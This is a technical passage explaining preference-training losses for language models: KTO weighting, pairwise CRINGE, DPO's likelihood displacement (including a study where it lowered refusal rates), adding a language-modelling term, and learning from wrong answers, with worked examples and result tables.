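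Both losses flatten at either extreme. With β at 0.1, *z* at 0 and λ_U at 1, the size of the gradient on an undesirable reply's log-probability is 0.025 when *r* is 0, but 0.0007 when *r* is −50 or +50. KTO therefore almost stops suppressing a reply that has become very unlikely, much like the loss Zhang and colleagues proposed for unlearning. It also nearly ignores any reply whose label strongly conflicts with the model's probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that such labels are often wrong, which matters for data like the BlenderBot 3 dislikes. However, the model may also fail to learn from correct labels on difficult examples.

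The separate weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of labels. With *n*_D desirable and *n*_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

1 ≤ (λ_D × *n*_D) / (λ_U × *n*_U) ≤ 1.5

With ten undesirable replies for every desirable one, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better for preventing toxicity, where avoiding bad replies matters more than producing good ones.

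To test this, they split preference pairs into single examples, labelling preferred replies desirable and rejected ones undesirable, then discarded up to 90% of the desirable replies. With λ_D at 13.33, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the remaining examples still beat one trained with DPO on all the pairs, as judged by GPT-4.

In another test, they used KTO to train Mistral-7B on only one reply per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The model won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's own replies, against 65.2% for KTO with all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so the test shows that KTO can work without paired replies but not that it is better than DPO.

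*MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to reduce factual errors in reasoning models, describes the separate treatment of the two labels as robust to imbalance. In the Llama experiment, however, the researchers had reset the weights to suit the imbalance. Even with balanced labels, results depended on the weights. The next table shows another 7-billion-parameter model's scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, with λ_U fixed at 1.

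| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, λ_D = 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| KTO, λ_D = 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| KTO, λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

A λ_D of 1.33 is within the recommended range but lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by seven points, so the range is only a starting point for a search.

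Ethayarajh and colleagues also fine-tuned models with control tokens, the method that had worked best for Korbak and colleagues in pretraining. DPO did better than control tokens, though the difference was significant only in models with at least 13 billion parameters. For data that comes in pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to beat KTO if the preferences contain little noise and few contradictions.

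### Pairwise CRINGE

KTO made DPO's comparison with a reference model usable for single labels. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, worked in the other direction and adapted the CRINGE loss to pairs. The original version adds the language-modelling loss on desirable replies to α times the CRINGE loss on undesirable ones. The pairwise version multiplies this whole sum by a gate:

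gate = sigmoid((*b* − *M*) / τ), where *M* = log P(preferred reply) − log P(rejected reply)

The setting *b* determines the margin *M* at which the loss switches off, and τ determines how gradually this happens. With *b* = 5 and τ = 1, the gate is 0.99 when the two replies are equally likely, 0.5 when the preferred one is about 150 times as likely, and 0.007 when it is about 22,000 times as likely. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model does not yet separate clearly. The gate's own gradient also increases the margin directly.

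Xu, Lee and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for training models to follow instructions. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on 10,000 example replies, and trained it on 10,000 human preference pairs. For a second round, the model wrote four replies to each of 20,000 new prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. The scores are the percentage of 805 prompts on which a language model preferred the trained model's reply to the reply from Davinci-003, an OpenAI model.

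| Method | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original CRINGE | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| CRINGE with an on–off gate | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

The starting model won 36.7% of its comparisons and a PPO model won 48.5%. The paper's main comparison is between two rounds of pairwise CRINGE and one round of DPO, which differ by 4.5 percentage points. With equal rounds, the gap is 1.8 points after one round and 1.1 after two. A sample of 805 prompts has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so these smaller gaps do not establish that either method is better. The evidence for the gate is stronger, since adding it to the original loss raised the win rate by about six or seven points. The original loss treats every rejected reply as bad, even if it is acceptable.

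The gate had a similar benefit in a repetition test with GPT-2 Medium. After one round, repeated three-token runs fell from 15.2 per output to 1.18 with the original loss and 1.39 with the pairwise loss. But generation F1 fell slightly with the original loss, from 0.117 to 0.113, and rose to 0.124 with the pairwise loss.

### How training can make the preferred reply less likely

DPO's loss depends only on how the preferred reply's probability changes relative to the rejected reply's. With β at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.49 if the preferred reply becomes ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. It falls by the same amount if both replies become less likely, the preferred one by a factor of 10 and the rejected one by a factor of 1,000.

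Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this second outcome likelihood displacement. Training lowers the loss, but the preferred replies become less likely on average, so the lost probability must go to some other reply. The paper calls displacement benign if that reply is about as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if it is much worse.

This can happen with one-token replies because the logits can't move independently. If they could, DPO's gradient would only raise the preferred token's logit and lower the rejected token's by the same amount. But each logit is the product of the core's vector and a row of the output table, so a change to the vector moves all of them. To widen the gap between the two logits, training moves the vector in the direction of the preferred token's row minus the rejected token's row. If the two rows are similar, most of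 what they have in common cancels, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's logit more than the preferred token's.

Suppose people prefer "No" to "Never", and the only other possible reply is "Yes". The rows of the output table are (1, 1) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", and the core's vector is (−1, 4), so the logits are 3, 2 and 1. The vector moves in the direction of the preferred row minus the rejected row, which is (−1, 0). The results in the table are for a fixed output table and steps of length 1.

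| | Vector | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (−1, 4) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.693 |
| After one step | (−2, 4) | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.644 |
| After two steps | (−3, 4) | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.598 |

The loss falls at each step, but the model ends up giving the opposite answer. In real training the output table also changes, which directly raises the logit of "No". Displacement therefore occurs only when the change in the vector has a stronger effect.

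Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. They trained OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never", using a different single prompt in each of ten runs. On average, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were mostly other spellings such as "yes", which is harmless.

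In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. They had each model write two replies to every request and labelled refusals as preferable. The models already refused most requests, and for over 70% of requests both replies were refusals, so DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. Although no pair in the data labelled compliance as preferable to a refusal, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

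### Adding the language-modelling loss on preferred replies

An obvious remedy is to train on the preferred reply in the ordinary way as well:

L = L_DPO + α × (language-modelling loss on the preferred reply, averaged over its tokens)

The added term has a stronger effect as the preferred reply becomes less likely, so it counteracts displacement. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested it on reasoning problems with Llama-2-70B-chat in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. The model wrote 30 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and the researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that reached a wrong one. They set α to 1 after trying values from 0.25 to 2. The table shows accuracy after one round of training.

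| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Language-modelling loss on correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, combining DPO with the language-modelling loss beat either loss alone by a wide margin. DPO alone made the correct solutions less likely during training. Training with only the language-modelling loss made the wrong solutions nearly as likely as the correct ones, presumably because the two share most of their wording. Fine-tuning on correct solutions before DPO did not help, giving 60.3% accuracy, so the two losses had to be applied at the same time. Repeating the procedure with newly written solutions raised accuracy to 81.6% after four rounds.

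Pang and colleagues generated both solutions in each pair with the model itself, so both were fairly likely under the model from the start. They say it is unclear whether the added term is necessary for replies from other sources. Their tasks also have definite right answers, which guarantees a real difference between the two solutions.

Razin and colleagues added the same kind of term in their refusal experiment, where that difference was often missing. It prevented the fall in refusals, but removing the pairs that caused the problem raised the refusal rate further. To find those pairs, they add up the core's vectors over all tokens of each reply. If *H*⁺ is the sum for the preferred reply and *H*⁻ the sum for the rejected one, the similarity score is

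*H*⁺ · *H*⁻ − |*H*⁺|²

Pairs with higher scores caused more displacement on two preference datasets, whereas the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other barely predicted it. The length-adjusted score was highest for pairs of two refusals or two compliant replies. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again when they kept more. The added term can keep the probability of a preferred refusal from falling, but it can't teach the model a distinction that the two replies don't show.

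Researchers are still looking for a loss that avoids the problem. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), for example, aims to suppress the rejected reply while preserving the preferred one.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so developers can use reinforcement learning without human preferences. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and each gets a reward of +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the effects of the two rewards by training one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct solutions and another only on its wrong ones, using 7,500 competition problems.

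The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. PPO and GRPO are standard algorithms that use both kinds of solution.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
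| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with correct ones at weight 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

The model that learned only from its mistakes did nearly as well in one attempt as those trained with PPO and GRPO, and it kept its ability to find a solution within 256 attempts. Training on correct solutions alone made the model's answers less varied, so extra attempts helped less. The MATH results are more reliable because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is just two problems.

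The form of the penalty explains part of the difference between this success and the poor results of penalising wrong solutions in Mu and colleagues' experiment. Zhu and colleagues analyse a loss equal to the probability *p* of each token in a wrong solution. Its gradient is *p*(1 − *p*) on that token's logit and −*p* × *p*ⱼ on the logit of each other token *j*. For a full stop or a copied number with a probability of 0.99, the gradient on its own logit is only 0.01, compared with 0.99 for unlikelihood. As with unlikelihood, the lost probability goes mainly to tokens that were already likely.

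The source of the wrong solutions probably matters as much. PPO and GRPO divide *p* by its value before the update, so their gradient is initially 1 − *p*, the same as for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent ruins models when the undesirable texts are fixed, but in reinforcement learning the model writes new solutions during training. These seldom contain unlikely tokens, and a mistake the model stops making is no longer penalised. Mu and colleagues instead used wrong solutions that were fixed in advance.

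The method can only redirect a model towards answers to which it already gives a reasonable probability. For example, Zhu and colleagues' second model, Qwen3-4B, solved 94.5% of the MATH problems in one attempt when using its mode for reasoning at length before answering. They trained it with that mode switched off. Training on wrong solutions alone brought its score to 94.0%, while training on correct ones alone brought no improvement. Both of their models came from the Qwen family and were already strong at mathematics. A model without that knowledge would have fewer good answers to be redirected towards.

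*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on Hamdan and Yuret's finding that models learn more from near misses than from irrelevant errors. It uses reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, which serve as negative examples. It also cites recent evidence that imitating wrong reasoning can improve results on unfamiliar kinds of problem. This may be because many steps in a wrong solution are sound, though a single label for the whole solution doesn't distinguish them from the bad ones.

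### Ordinary text or a reference model

Of these methods, only InstructGPT's still trains on ordinary text. Some of the others apply the language-modelling loss to preferred replies, some compare the model with a reference model, some do both, and some do neither.

| Method | Text for the language-modelling loss | Use of a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Pretraining text | Penalty for drift, measured on the model's own replies |
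| DPO | None | Comparison on the two labelled replies |
| DPO with the added term | Preferred replies | Comparison on the two labelled replies |
| KTO | None | Comparison on each labelled reply, with a general estimate of drift |
| Pairwise CRINGE | Preferred replies | None |
| Reinforcement learning from checked answers | None | Often a very small penalty for drift, or none |

Xu, Lee and colleagues left out a drift penalty because their models showed no sign of deteriorating without one. Zhu and colleagues note that reasoning models often do better without the penalty.

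InstructGPT needed both a drift penalty and ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues removed the pretraining text from the training of their 1.3-billion-parameter model and raised the penalty's weight, β, as far as 2, a hundred times its usual value. The model did not recover its scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and its reward fell sharply. It recovered the scores when training included pretraining text with a weight, γ, of at least 20. The penalty probably fell short because it applies only to replies to customers' prompts, so the model can change freely on other kinds of text. Even with pretraining text, contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

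DPO's comparison restrains the model even less, because it covers only the two labelled replies. In the example with "No" and "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose from 0.09 to 0.88 without adding anything to the loss. A penalty measured on the model's own replies would have grown as "Yes" became common. KTO estimates general drift, but Ethayarajh and colleagues send no gradient through that estimate, so it changes how strongly each labelled reply counts but does not directly reduce the drift.
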